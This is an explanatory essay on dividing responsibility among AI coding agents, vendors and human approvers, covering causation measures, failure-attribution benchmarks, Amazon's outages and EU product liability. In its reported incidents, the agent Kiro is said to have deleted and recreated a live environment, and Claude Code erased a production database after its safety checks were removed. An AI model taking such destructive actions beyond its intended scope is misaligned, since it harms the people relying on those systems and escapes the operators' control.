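All of these tools look for a bad commit, and sometimes there isn't one. Suppose the hotel's code stores prices in dollars. One vendor's agent changes them to cents to avoid rounding errors, and correctly updates every part of the code that reads a price. The same afternoon, another vendor's agent, working from that morning's copy, adds a 10% deposit for moved bookings and correctly treats the price as dollars. The edits are in different files, so Git merges them without a warning.

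| Prices in cents? | Deposit added? | Deposit on a $180 booking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | None |
| Yes | No | None |
| No | Yes | $18 |
| Yes | Yes | $1,800 |

Each agent's tests passed on its own copy. After the merge, `blame` on the deposit line lists the agent that wrote the deposit code. Bisect stops at the merge or at whichever edit happened to reach the shared code second. The result from SZZ depends on the repair, so whoever writes the repair can choose the suspect, perhaps without realising it. SZZ points to the deposit agent if the engineer divides by 100 in the deposit code, and to the other agent if the engineer changes the prices back to dollars.

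The hotel would do better to ask who should have noticed that two agents were changing related code at once. That could be the person who assigned both tasks or the person who merged the results without rerunning the tests.

### When removing one cause changes nothing

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Both edits to the hotel's prices meet this test, because undoing either would have prevented the $1,800 charge.

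The but-for test fails when either of two faults would have led to the harm without the other. Suppose one vendor's agent writes guests' card numbers into a log file (fault A). Another vendor's agent makes the folder of logs public (fault B), and a badly written build script copies the same folder to the hotel's public website (fault C). B and C go live in the same release, and a stranger takes the numbers. If either B or C had been absent, the numbers would still have leaked through the other. Neither is therefore a but-for cause, and the second vendor and the script's owner can each truthfully say that their own mistake made no difference.

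The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with this in 2001 by letting the investigator imagine changes to the other factors as well. Their definition of an actual cause, meaning something that caused a particular event and not just events of that kind, has three conditions. Put roughly, X caused the harm if:

1. X and the harm both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other factors under which the harm depends on X. With X in place, the harm must still occur under that setting, even if the investigator restores any of the steps between X and the harm to how they really went.
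3. X includes nothing superfluous.

Fault B qualifies because the leak depends on it once C is gone. Fault C qualifies in the same way.

The restriction in condition 2 rules out causes that came too late. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* takes an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, but it didn't actually hit anything. If the investigator removes Suzy's throw while keeping that fact fixed, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw is not a cause. Similarly, if the stranger had taken the card numbers at nine in the morning and the build script had published them at noon, the script would not have caused that theft. An investigator could therefore use an accurate time in an audit log to remove a party from the list.

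### Degrees of responsibility

Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, something either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern turned this into a scale. A cause's degree of responsibility is

*1 / (k + 1)*

where k is the smallest number of other factors that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. Anything that is not a cause gets 0.

If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each of the six supporters is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

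In the card leak, fault A has a degree of 1, because the numbers would have been safe without it. B and C each have a degree of 1/2, because each becomes decisive only if the other changes. The three degrees add up to 2, so they can't be used directly as shares of a bill.

The degree also depends on which imagined changes the investigator allows. If the only way to make Suzy's throw decisive is to suppose that Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's degree is 1/2. If the investigator can also suppose that Billy throws and misses, her degree is 1, because his rock did not in fact hit. Chockler and Halpern discuss both versions. Two experts could therefore agree on every fact in a log and still calculate different degrees.

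### Dividing a loss with the Shapley value

A Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, does produce shares that add up to the whole. The investigator imagines the faults arriving one at a time, records how much loss each one adds when it arrives, and averages the result over every possible order:

*share of a fault = average over all orders of (loss once it has arrived − loss just before)*

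For the card leak there are six orders. In each, the whole loss appears at the moment when A and at least one of the other two are present:

| Order of arrival | Fault that completes the leak |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

Fault A completes the leak in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If the leak cost $600,000, A's share would be $400,000 and the others' $100,000 each. Scaling the degrees of responsibility down until they add up to 1 would instead give $300,000, $150,000 and $150,000. Both calculations are correct, so the $100,000 difference for A comes entirely from the choice of method.

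Moonwell's bad debt came to $1,779,044. Suppose the loss required three factors: the wrong price formula, the missing test, and an audit that failed to catch the error. The third is assumed for the example, since nobody has established that the audit should have caught it. Each factor is then a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. The loss appears only when the last factor is added, and each factor is last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley share of one third, or $593,015.

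These shares are assigned to factors, but someone has to pay them. If Moonwell's contributors were responsible for both the formula and the test, and the auditor for the audit, the contributors would owe $1,186,029 for their two factors. But an investigator could instead treat the contributors and the auditor as the two units. Both were necessary, so each would pay half, or $889,522. That choice of units would add almost $300,000 to the auditor's share.

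It is also uncertain whether a more careful audit would have found the problem. Suppose the chance was 40%. Then there is a 60% chance that the audit made no difference, in which case the loss is split equally between the formula and the test. Weighting each possibility by its probability assigns about $237,206 to the audit and about $770,919 each to the formula and the test.

For faults in code, an engineer can check some of this directly. Three faults have eight combinations, and they can often build and run all eight, but ten faults have 1,024. Nobody can rerun an audit or a hurried approval this way, so the figures for those factors will usually be guesses.

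### Causes without fault

Neither measure shows who did something wrong. The agent that changed the hotel's prices to cents did the job properly, yet it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of one half. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definition of degree of responsibility, and conceded that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

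The size of a contribution can drop out as well. In another of their examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can hold 999 pounds, so it collapses. Removing either load would have saved it, so both people have a degree of 1 and a Shapley share of one half, although most people would probably hold the first more responsible. (Chockler and Halpern give the degree as 1/2, which does not seem to follow from their own definition.)

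They propose a separate measure, the degree of blame, which takes account of what a person knew before acting. It is an average over the situations that the person considered possible:

*degree of blame = sum of (probability of a situation × degree of responsibility in it)*

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one of their rifles has live bullets but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Degree of blame comes closer to the ordinary meaning of blame, but someone still has to decide which knowledge counts. If Dana had no idea that moving a booking triggered a second payment, her degree of blame would be 0 based on what she knew, but it could be high based on what a manager in her position should have known. Chockler and Halpern expect lawyers to argue about which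 knowledge counts, and courts that divide a loss have their own rules for comparing the parties' conduct.

Two of the three Moonwell factors are omissions. An omission leaves no commit, so `blame`, bisect and SZZ can't find it, and the investigator has to add it to the list by hand.

But many people failed to write that test, including Moonwell's contributors, its token holders, and every programmer who has never heard of Moonwell. If any of them had written it and Moonwell had run it, the loss would not have happened, so each person's failure is a but-for cause. Adding 97 of these people to the list of factors would bring it to 100 and reduce the wrong formula's share from $593,015 to $17,790.

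To keep them off the list, the investigator has to say whose job the test was. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement of the definition that considers what is normal, because people tend to single out departures from it as causes. If the hotel's payments lead normally reviews every change to billing, skipping one review is a departure, but a receptionist's failure to review the same change is not. The investigator therefore has to establish who had the duty before calculating shares, because the calculation can't determine it. Anyone facing a large share also has an incentive to argue that many other people should have checked.

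### AI systems that look for the decisive step

An engineer can test a few suspect commits one by one, but a session log can contain hundreds of messages and commands. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to read the log of a failed run and identify the agent and step responsible.

Most of this work builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Software assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, and people built them in the other 58. For each run, people labelled the decisive error and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, so the label applies a but-for test to a single step. Because the label goes to the earliest such mistake, a later agent that should have caught it gets no share of the responsibility.

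The original methods gave a model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time, or repeatedly halved the log as bisect does, with the model's judgment in place of a test. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time. Identifying the right step was much harder. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original step accuracies as 25.5% for the automatically assembled teams and 8.8% for the hand-built ones.

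The best methods of 2026 first work out which steps relied on which. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map these connections, mark suspicious steps, and trace where each error came from and where it spread. The model then compares the candidates and chooses the decisive one. In one run, a team had to count the films that two rankings had in common. A browsing agent fetched the correct table at step 12, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA chose step 16, as the human annotators had.

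In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) also build a map of the run, but then have an agent explore it backwards. They instruct the agent to move the blame to an earlier step only if it can confirm in the original log that the error came from there.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) concentrates on handoffs between agents. For each handoff it examines, a model judges whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed on an existing one, or repaired it. This distinction would be the main point in a dispute between the two agents' vendors, because the error may appear in both agents' output. The map of connections alone gave mixed results. Adding these judgements raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in all four sets of runs where Guo and colleagues tested this.

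The table gives each method's accuracy on Who&When. Bakish and colleagues and Guo and colleagues reported separate results for the two kinds of team, and the table combines each paper's results.

| Study | Model | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 47.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Jev | 64.1% | 46.7% |

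Each study used a different model, so the table doesn't show which method is best. All three improve greatly on the 2025 results, but even the best gets the step wrong nearly half the time. Failures in the hand-built teams are still much harder to diagnose. Bakish and colleagues found the right step in 17 of those 58 runs, and Guo and colleagues in 18.

The layout of the log can greatly affect accuracy. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the automatically assembled teams rose from 20.6% to 48.4%. The newer Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points, presumably because it could already infer the grouping.

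Scores are higher when researchers create the failures themselves. In *Who&When Pro*, they replayed a successful run up to a certain step, injected an error and let the run continue, which produced 12,326 failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only the cases where the injection turned success into failure, so the injected error is a but-for cause. DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs and named the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs that counted towards the agent score.

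### How much of the score is skill

Injected errors may be easier to find because the injection leaves traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. A simple word-based classifier that read the reasoning in each step separately identified the injected error in 95% to 100% of runs. On one of these systems, three general-purpose models that read the whole log identified it in only 56% to 59% of runs.

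In that system, the recorded reasoning also stopped at the injected error in 310 of 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most nine points. DeFA's sample includes runs from both systems, but its models had no such training, so its 80.3% probably isn't due only to this flaw. If a vendor advertises a near-perfect score for a specially trained fault-finder, however, the tool might just have learned to spot where the text stops.

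Natural failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs by an AI customer-service agent and looked for an action after which the agent could no longer complete the task. They found one in only 66 runs, or 11.1%. In the rest, the agent had typically given up while success was still possible. By convention, the step where it gave up, usually the last, is then labeled as decisive. On three sets of these runs, always choosing the last step matched the label between 67% and 96% of the time, with no need to read the runs.

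Who&When has less of this problem. Always choosing the first step is right in about 16% of runs by automatically assembled teams, and always choosing the last step is right in about 12% of runs by hand-built teams. The 2026 methods are right much more often, so they must be using the content to some extent.

Coding agents' failures look more like the customer-service ones. In 198 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repair tasks, Naagarajan and Streif found a point of no return in only 7.6%, as would be expected, since an agent can nearly always edit the code again. Likewise, the hotel's missing refund could have been added at any later step.

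Another obstacle is that a run can contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81.1% of the 143 runs in a benchmark called TRAIL have more than one marked error, with an average of about four. Coding runs are also long. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes 86 failed coding runs that averaged 119.7 steps. At least two of three human annotators agreed on a label in 91.9% of these runs, so about one run in twelve had no majority label to test a model against.

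A more direct check, where possible, is to correct the suspected step and run the task again. *AgenTracer* used such replays to produce labelled failures for training. An agent may behave differently each time, so one successful rerun proves little, and an investigator would need to run both the corrected and uncorrected versions several times. The hotel could do this only if it still had the same model and tools and a copy of the code from that day.

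Before blaming any agent, an investigator should also check whether the task was faulty. Dana's request didn't mention refunds, and her vendor might argue that the agent did what she asked. *Verifying the Verifiers* tests AutoTriage, a system that separates agents' failures from defective tasks on a software benchmark. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, AutoTriage's best version, which could run the code, scored 0.833, close to the 0.929 that two human annotators would typically score. Weaker models tended to attribute agents' failures to the task, which would favour the vendor over the customer who wrote the request.

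## Making one person answer for the result

The most common rule in practice holds whoever submits or approves a change responsible for all of it, however much of it an AI agent wrote, much as a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for every citation. This avoids calculating each contributor's share. After the double charges, the hotel would only have to look up who submitted the payment code (Dana) and who merged it (Tom). It would not need to find out which vendor's agent had left out the refund.

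The rule is easy to apply and works with any number of agents. Whether it is fair to Dana and Tom depends on whether either of them could realistically have found the mistake.

### People and organisations

The Linux kernel's rules require the person who signs off to take "full responsibility for the contribution". An AI assistant that fixes a bug must report anything it could not build or test and must never send a bug report itself. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, the rules shipped with Linux 7.0. The rules assign no duties to the submitter's employer, although many kernel developers contribute as part of their jobs.

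Fedora, a free operating system built on the Linux kernel, adopted a similar policy in October 2025. Under the policy, the contributor is always the author and is accountable for the whole contribution. Reviewers may use AI to analyse a contribution, but they must make the final judgement themselves.

Bhave and colleagues, whose tritium program follows a nuclear quality standard, divide responsibility between two people. The person directing the agent is the author and answers for everything submitted, even if the agent typed nearly all of it. A second person must then verify the work and decide whether to accept it. An AI reviewer can help but doesn't count as the second person. The standard also requires the organisation to document its process and use qualified people.

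Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance that the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, treats a company as accountable for what the agents it deploys do. The company should divide duties among its managers, technical teams and users, and agree with outside vendors on theirs. People should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the company should check that this oversight works, because people tend to trust a system that has usually been right.

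Under a rule like the kernel's, Dana would answer for the missing refund. Under Singapore's framework, the hotel would also have to explain why it let a manager with no knowledge of the payment system submit changes to it. The kernel's approach makes sense for an open-source project, which has little power over contributors except to refuse their work. A company hires its staff, trains them and sets their workload, so it has less excuse for leaving all the responsibility to the individual.

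### The Kiro interruption

Amazon sells a coding agent called Kiro and has pushed its own engineers to use it. In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, February 2026).

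Amazon blamed an AWS outage on "user error, not AI error" and called the involvement of its AI tool, Kiro, a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee had broader permissions than expected. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people's approval to push changes, but in this case had its operator's permissions.

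In its published reply, Amazon described an "extremely limited event" that affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It argued that the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool, or with none.

Amazon does not deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment. If Kiro did, the interruption would not have happened without both its decision and the excessive permissions. A person with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but might have realised that this was a bad idea. Amazon's comparison is a good argument for fixing the permissions, but it doesn't show that Kiro made a sensible choice.

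After the event, Amazon added another human check, among other safeguards, by requiring peer review for access to production (live) systems.

The two sides also disagree about whether this was an isolated case. Several employees told the Financial Times that it was at least the second recent disruption involving Amazon's AI tools, and a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The newspaper later reported that Amazon said the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which leaves open the possibility that it affected an internal one.

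### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 users reported problems (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). Amazon attributed the outage to a faulty software deployment. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site in one week.

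Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked engineers to attend a meeting about the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". The newspaper also reported that the note would require junior and mid-level engineers to have a more senior engineer sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg adds that somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

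Amazon rejected much of this. It said only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied that engineers working with AI faced new approval requirements, and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions.

But Amazon seems to have tightened its reviews. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. If the reset applied to both human and AI-assisted changes, Amazon could have introduced it and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI. It would still be unclear whether Treadwell had asked for senior sign-off.

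Even Amazon's account of the wiki incident involves more than one contributor. Somebody left the page out of date, the tool drew bad advice from it, and an engineer followed that advice. Amazon added that its systems had allowed the team's error "to have broader impact than it should have". Amazon thereby partly admitted organisational fault, although it still described the cause as user error unrelated to AI.

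In the Kiro case, Amazon was the vendor, the deployer and the employer. As the vendor, it had a commercial reason to show that Kiro was safe. As the deployer, it controlled Kiro's access to live systems. As the employer, it could discipline the people who used Kiro, and according to Engadget it had set a goal of 80% weekly use. If Kiro had deleted an outside customer's system, the customer would have had its own records and a reason to challenge the vendor's explanation. At Amazon, the people best placed to challenge the company's explanation were its employees, who spoke anonymously.

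The newsletter Last Week in AWS accused Amazon of putting more effort into defending its AI's reputation than its engineers'. That is a critic's interpretation, and Amazon did not name the engineer in its replies. By October, Amazon was at least putting less weight on AI use as a target. Terkowitz (2026) told staff in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that long-term outcomes were a better measure than AI adoption or the number of code changes, but maintained that those figures still correlated with results.

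### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes the danger that the newsletter referred to. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who barely controlled an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because an indicator light showed the command sent to the valve, not its position. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

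Tom could end up in a similar position at the hotel. He did not choose the agents or write the request, and without a handoff record he could not know that nobody had asked the reviewing agent about refunds. But his name is on the commit, so "Tom approved it" is an easy explanation for everyone else, including both vendors.

Defenders of the rule can reply that a named approver has a reason to check. In *Lacey*, lawyers at two firms each assumed somebody else had verified the citations. If one of them had known in advance that they alone would answer for any mistake, they would probably have looked up the cases. When the approver is named, everyone else also knows whom to warn.

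Sometimes the nearest person did have control. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code make and carry out changes to a website from start to finish. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete and erased the live site and years of course data. AWS support helped restore the data. Claude Code can be set to ask permission before it acts, and Grigorev blamed himself for relying on it too much and removing the safety checks, which seems fair. The Kiro case is harder to judge because Amazon has not explained who set the engineer's permissions or whether the engineer knew how broad they were.

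### How closely people check

The case for a named approver is weaker if the approver doesn't read the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered that merged pull requests per engineer double within twelve months. It covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

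| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

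The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with no written comment rose from roughly 56% to 69%. Some approvals without comments may follow careful reading, but an investigator can't tell which.

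This company gave its staff unlimited AI tools and an explicit target, so it may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The rate fell below 30% for developers the study calls "fleet operators", but it was only about 50% for that group in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole gap.

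Reviewers in those organisations also commented less on all pull requests, whether or not they used AI. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests that used AI and to 46% on the others. Requiring extra approval only for AI-assisted changes would therefore miss part of the decline in review comments.

The rates are much lower in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects. Only 12,975 had any recorded review, and agents alone reviewed 7,625 of those. The other 5,350, about 16% of the total, had a recorded human review. Maintainers may also have read some of the remaining pull requests without commenting.

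Workload is a likely reason. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 developers, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. When people do review agents' code, they may still do it carefully. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which human reviewers went through more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

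### Whether reviewers catch the faults

Careful reviewers miss things too. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Larissa Braz and colleagues asked 146 people to review code with a planted security flaw. Sixty of them could not find it even after a warning that it was there. The study predates coding agents, so it is best read as a reminder that human review was never very reliable.

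An AI reviewer may not fix this. Rosalia Tufano and colleagues, in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), had 29 experts review programs containing planted faults. Those who started from an AI-generated review found more minor faults than those working alone, but no more of the serious ones. They also tended to focus on the places the AI had pointed out. If the hotel's reviewing agent had commented only on style, Tom might have been less likely to notice the second payment.

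Human review sometimes catches what automated checks miss. An agent working for Bhave and colleagues left a term out of an equation, repeating an ambiguity in the published paper it was following, so the simulation overestimated the amount of trapped tritium. Automated checks alone did not expose the mistake, but a human reviewer and further testing did. The people involved understood the physics and had experimental results to compare with the output. Few people who approve ordinary business software have comparable expertise or reference data.

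He and colleagues found no sign that reduced human review led to worse code. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the lost human reviews would have caught few faults, or the AI reviewers caught the same ones.

These measures may also have missed the damage. A company that finds a fault in useful code will often repair it instead of reversing the whole change, as the hotel would probably do with its booking feature. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. They also had no data on outages or customers' losses. The results suggest that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they can't show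 that the remaining approvals were worth much.

### Feeling responsible for code one did not write

A named person might also take the duty less seriously if the code no longer feels like theirs. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 45% of their submitted code their own, compared with 81% for students without AI. Eleven of the 29 students who used ChatGPT would have listed it as the primary author or a co-author.

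People can remain willing to answer for work that feels less like their own, though. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) describes Seo, Deldari and Mentis's study of 30 people. The more the AI had contributed, the less the participants felt the code belonged to them, but their willingness to answer for it in a live system stayed comparatively stable.

Prominent programmers take the same position. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) analyses the writings of four, all of whom hold the human responsible for the outcome. One, Armin Ronacher, still treats every line "as my responsibility, judged as if I wrote it myself". But the paper also quotes the admission "These days I don't read much code anymore", and an Amazon engineer told Nolan that some people rely on AI so heavily that they have stopped reviewing code. People seem to keep accepting responsibility for code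 they no longer read closely, which makes it easy to find someone to blame but does little to prevent the harm.

### What an approver needs

The duty is fair only if the approver has enough time to do the job. If Tom has ninety pull requests to clear in an eight-hour day, he has five minutes and twenty seconds for each, with no breaks. Doerrfeld (2026) reports in *One engineer, 50 agents* that a single engineer on Amazon's Kiro team may have as many as 50 agents running at once. That could be manageable if the agents' work is easy to undo, and the team's head of engineering wants extra scrutiny for decisions that are hard to reverse. But nobody can read everything that 50 busy agents write, so an employer that expects an engineer to run that many should not treat the engineer's approval as proof of a full review.

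Tom also needs to know what he is approving, including the original request, which agents worked on it, what each one passed on and what the tests left out. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) reports that some developers expect to have to "review the AI review" as well as the code. If the vendor keeps the session log to itself, Tom can't do that properly, and the vendor has a weaker case that he should have noticed the mistake.

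The power to refuse is harder to use than to grant. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the official measure of success was the number of merged pull requests, so every refusal could count against a colleague. Bhave and colleagues give reviewers more support. Contributions that fail the tests or lack the required records go back to the author before anyone reviews them, and code that adds bulk but nothing useful counts as a defect. An approver may also need the power to restrict an agent's access to live systems, because an agent with its operator's permissions can act before anyone reviews the change.

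## European product liability law

Under European product liability law, an injured customer's claim would not depend on whether Tom had enough time to read the code. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for certain kinds of harm, even if everybody who worked on the product was careful. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product, and the new definition of "product" explicitly includes software.

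The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) includes recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that guide courts but don't bind them. According to the recitals, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on a remote server, and the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer.

The rules apply to products that a company places on the market, or first uses commercially, after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December". Since the 1985 directive covers only products launched before 9 December, neither law would have covered products launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December.

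### Which countries have adopted it

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany's Bundestag passed its law on 8 October and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. At least four of the 27 states have therefore finished, and probably a few more, because Reed Smith expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to do so in the autumn.

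Other member states will transpose the directive late. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet sent parliament a bill. In August, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

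In a country that missed the deadline for implementing the directive, an injured person would have to sue under the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. If the suit failed, the person could try to recover their loss from the state, which can be liable for the delay.

### One program, four companies

The directive mostly doesn't cover purely financial losses like those of the hotel's guests, so this section uses a different invented case. Company X sells a program that controls home heating. X wrote it with coding agents from two vendors, Y and Z. Y's agent wrote the frost protection, which should turn the heating on when a room gets too cold, but fails if the temperature sensor loses its connection. Z's agent wrote the phone screens, which work properly. Later W, a firm that installs the program, adds an "away" mode that turns the heating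 off when nobody is home. On a freezing night the sensor disconnects, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins €40,000 worth of furniture and carpets belonging to Marta, a homeowner.

X is the easiest party to hold liable. Article 4 defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, has somebody else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. X therefore can't avoid liability by showing that agents wrote every line. Under Article 8, X is also liable for defective components that it put into the program or allowed others to put in.

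Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. Z would not be liable on this basis, because its agent's work was sound. Y might be, if the code its agent wrote counts as a component.

W becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modified the program outside X's control and then supplied it to customers. Where product safety rules don't set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

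1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one, or increases the risk.

The away mode probably meets both, unless X had already considered what would happen if somebody turned the heating off in winter.

"Control" is harder to apply. X has control if it authorised or consented to W's change, but the definition also covers a manufacturer that can still supply updates. On a literal reading, W's change would be within X's control as long as X could send an update to Marta's copy, so W would not count as a manufacturer. The drafters seem unlikely to have wanted that result, since W did the work and X may not have known about it. A court could avoid it by considering only whether X had agreed to the change.

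| Company | Why it might be liable | Its best defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | It made the program | The fault arose later, outside its control |
| Y | Its agent wrote a faulty component | The fault came from X's design or instructions |
| Z | Its agent wrote part of the program | That part was not defective |
| W | It substantially modified the program | The fault was in a part that its change did not affect |

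X's defence would fail here because the frost protection was faulty from the start. W's defence is more plausible because W did not edit the frost protection. Marta could answer that the away mode still affected that part, because the fault was harmless while the heating stayed on.

Under the directive, a firm is not liable for a repair or other change that isn't substantial. This could leave a gap when many parties edit the same program. Suppose ten firms each made a small change without X's agreement, and the changes together caused the fault. X could argue that the fault arose after the sale, and each of the ten could argue that its own change wasn't substantial. Marta might have no claim against anyone, unless a court judged the changes together or treated each one as a separate product.

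Companies that build software only for themselves may also be covered. The directive applies to products first used in the course of business as well as to those placed on the market. Januschewsky, an Austrian communications professional who builds tools with Claude Code, reasons correctly that tools nobody else uses are never placed on the market, but a company's internal tools can still meet the first condition. The directive's definition of a manufacturer also includes someone who makes a product for their own use, so the hotel would probably be the manufacturer of its own booking system.

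### What the injured person has to prove

Marta has to prove that the program was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the recitals, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that AI-written code may contain errors would not protect X.

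She doesn't have the source code, but under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order X to disclose relevant evidence it has. That could include the commit history and any session logs X kept. The order has to be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, a defendant may have to compile new documents from what it holds. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a law-firm summary updated in August 2026, reports that Denmark's draft law expressly allows this, while Finland's limits courts to deciding how a party presents existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing.

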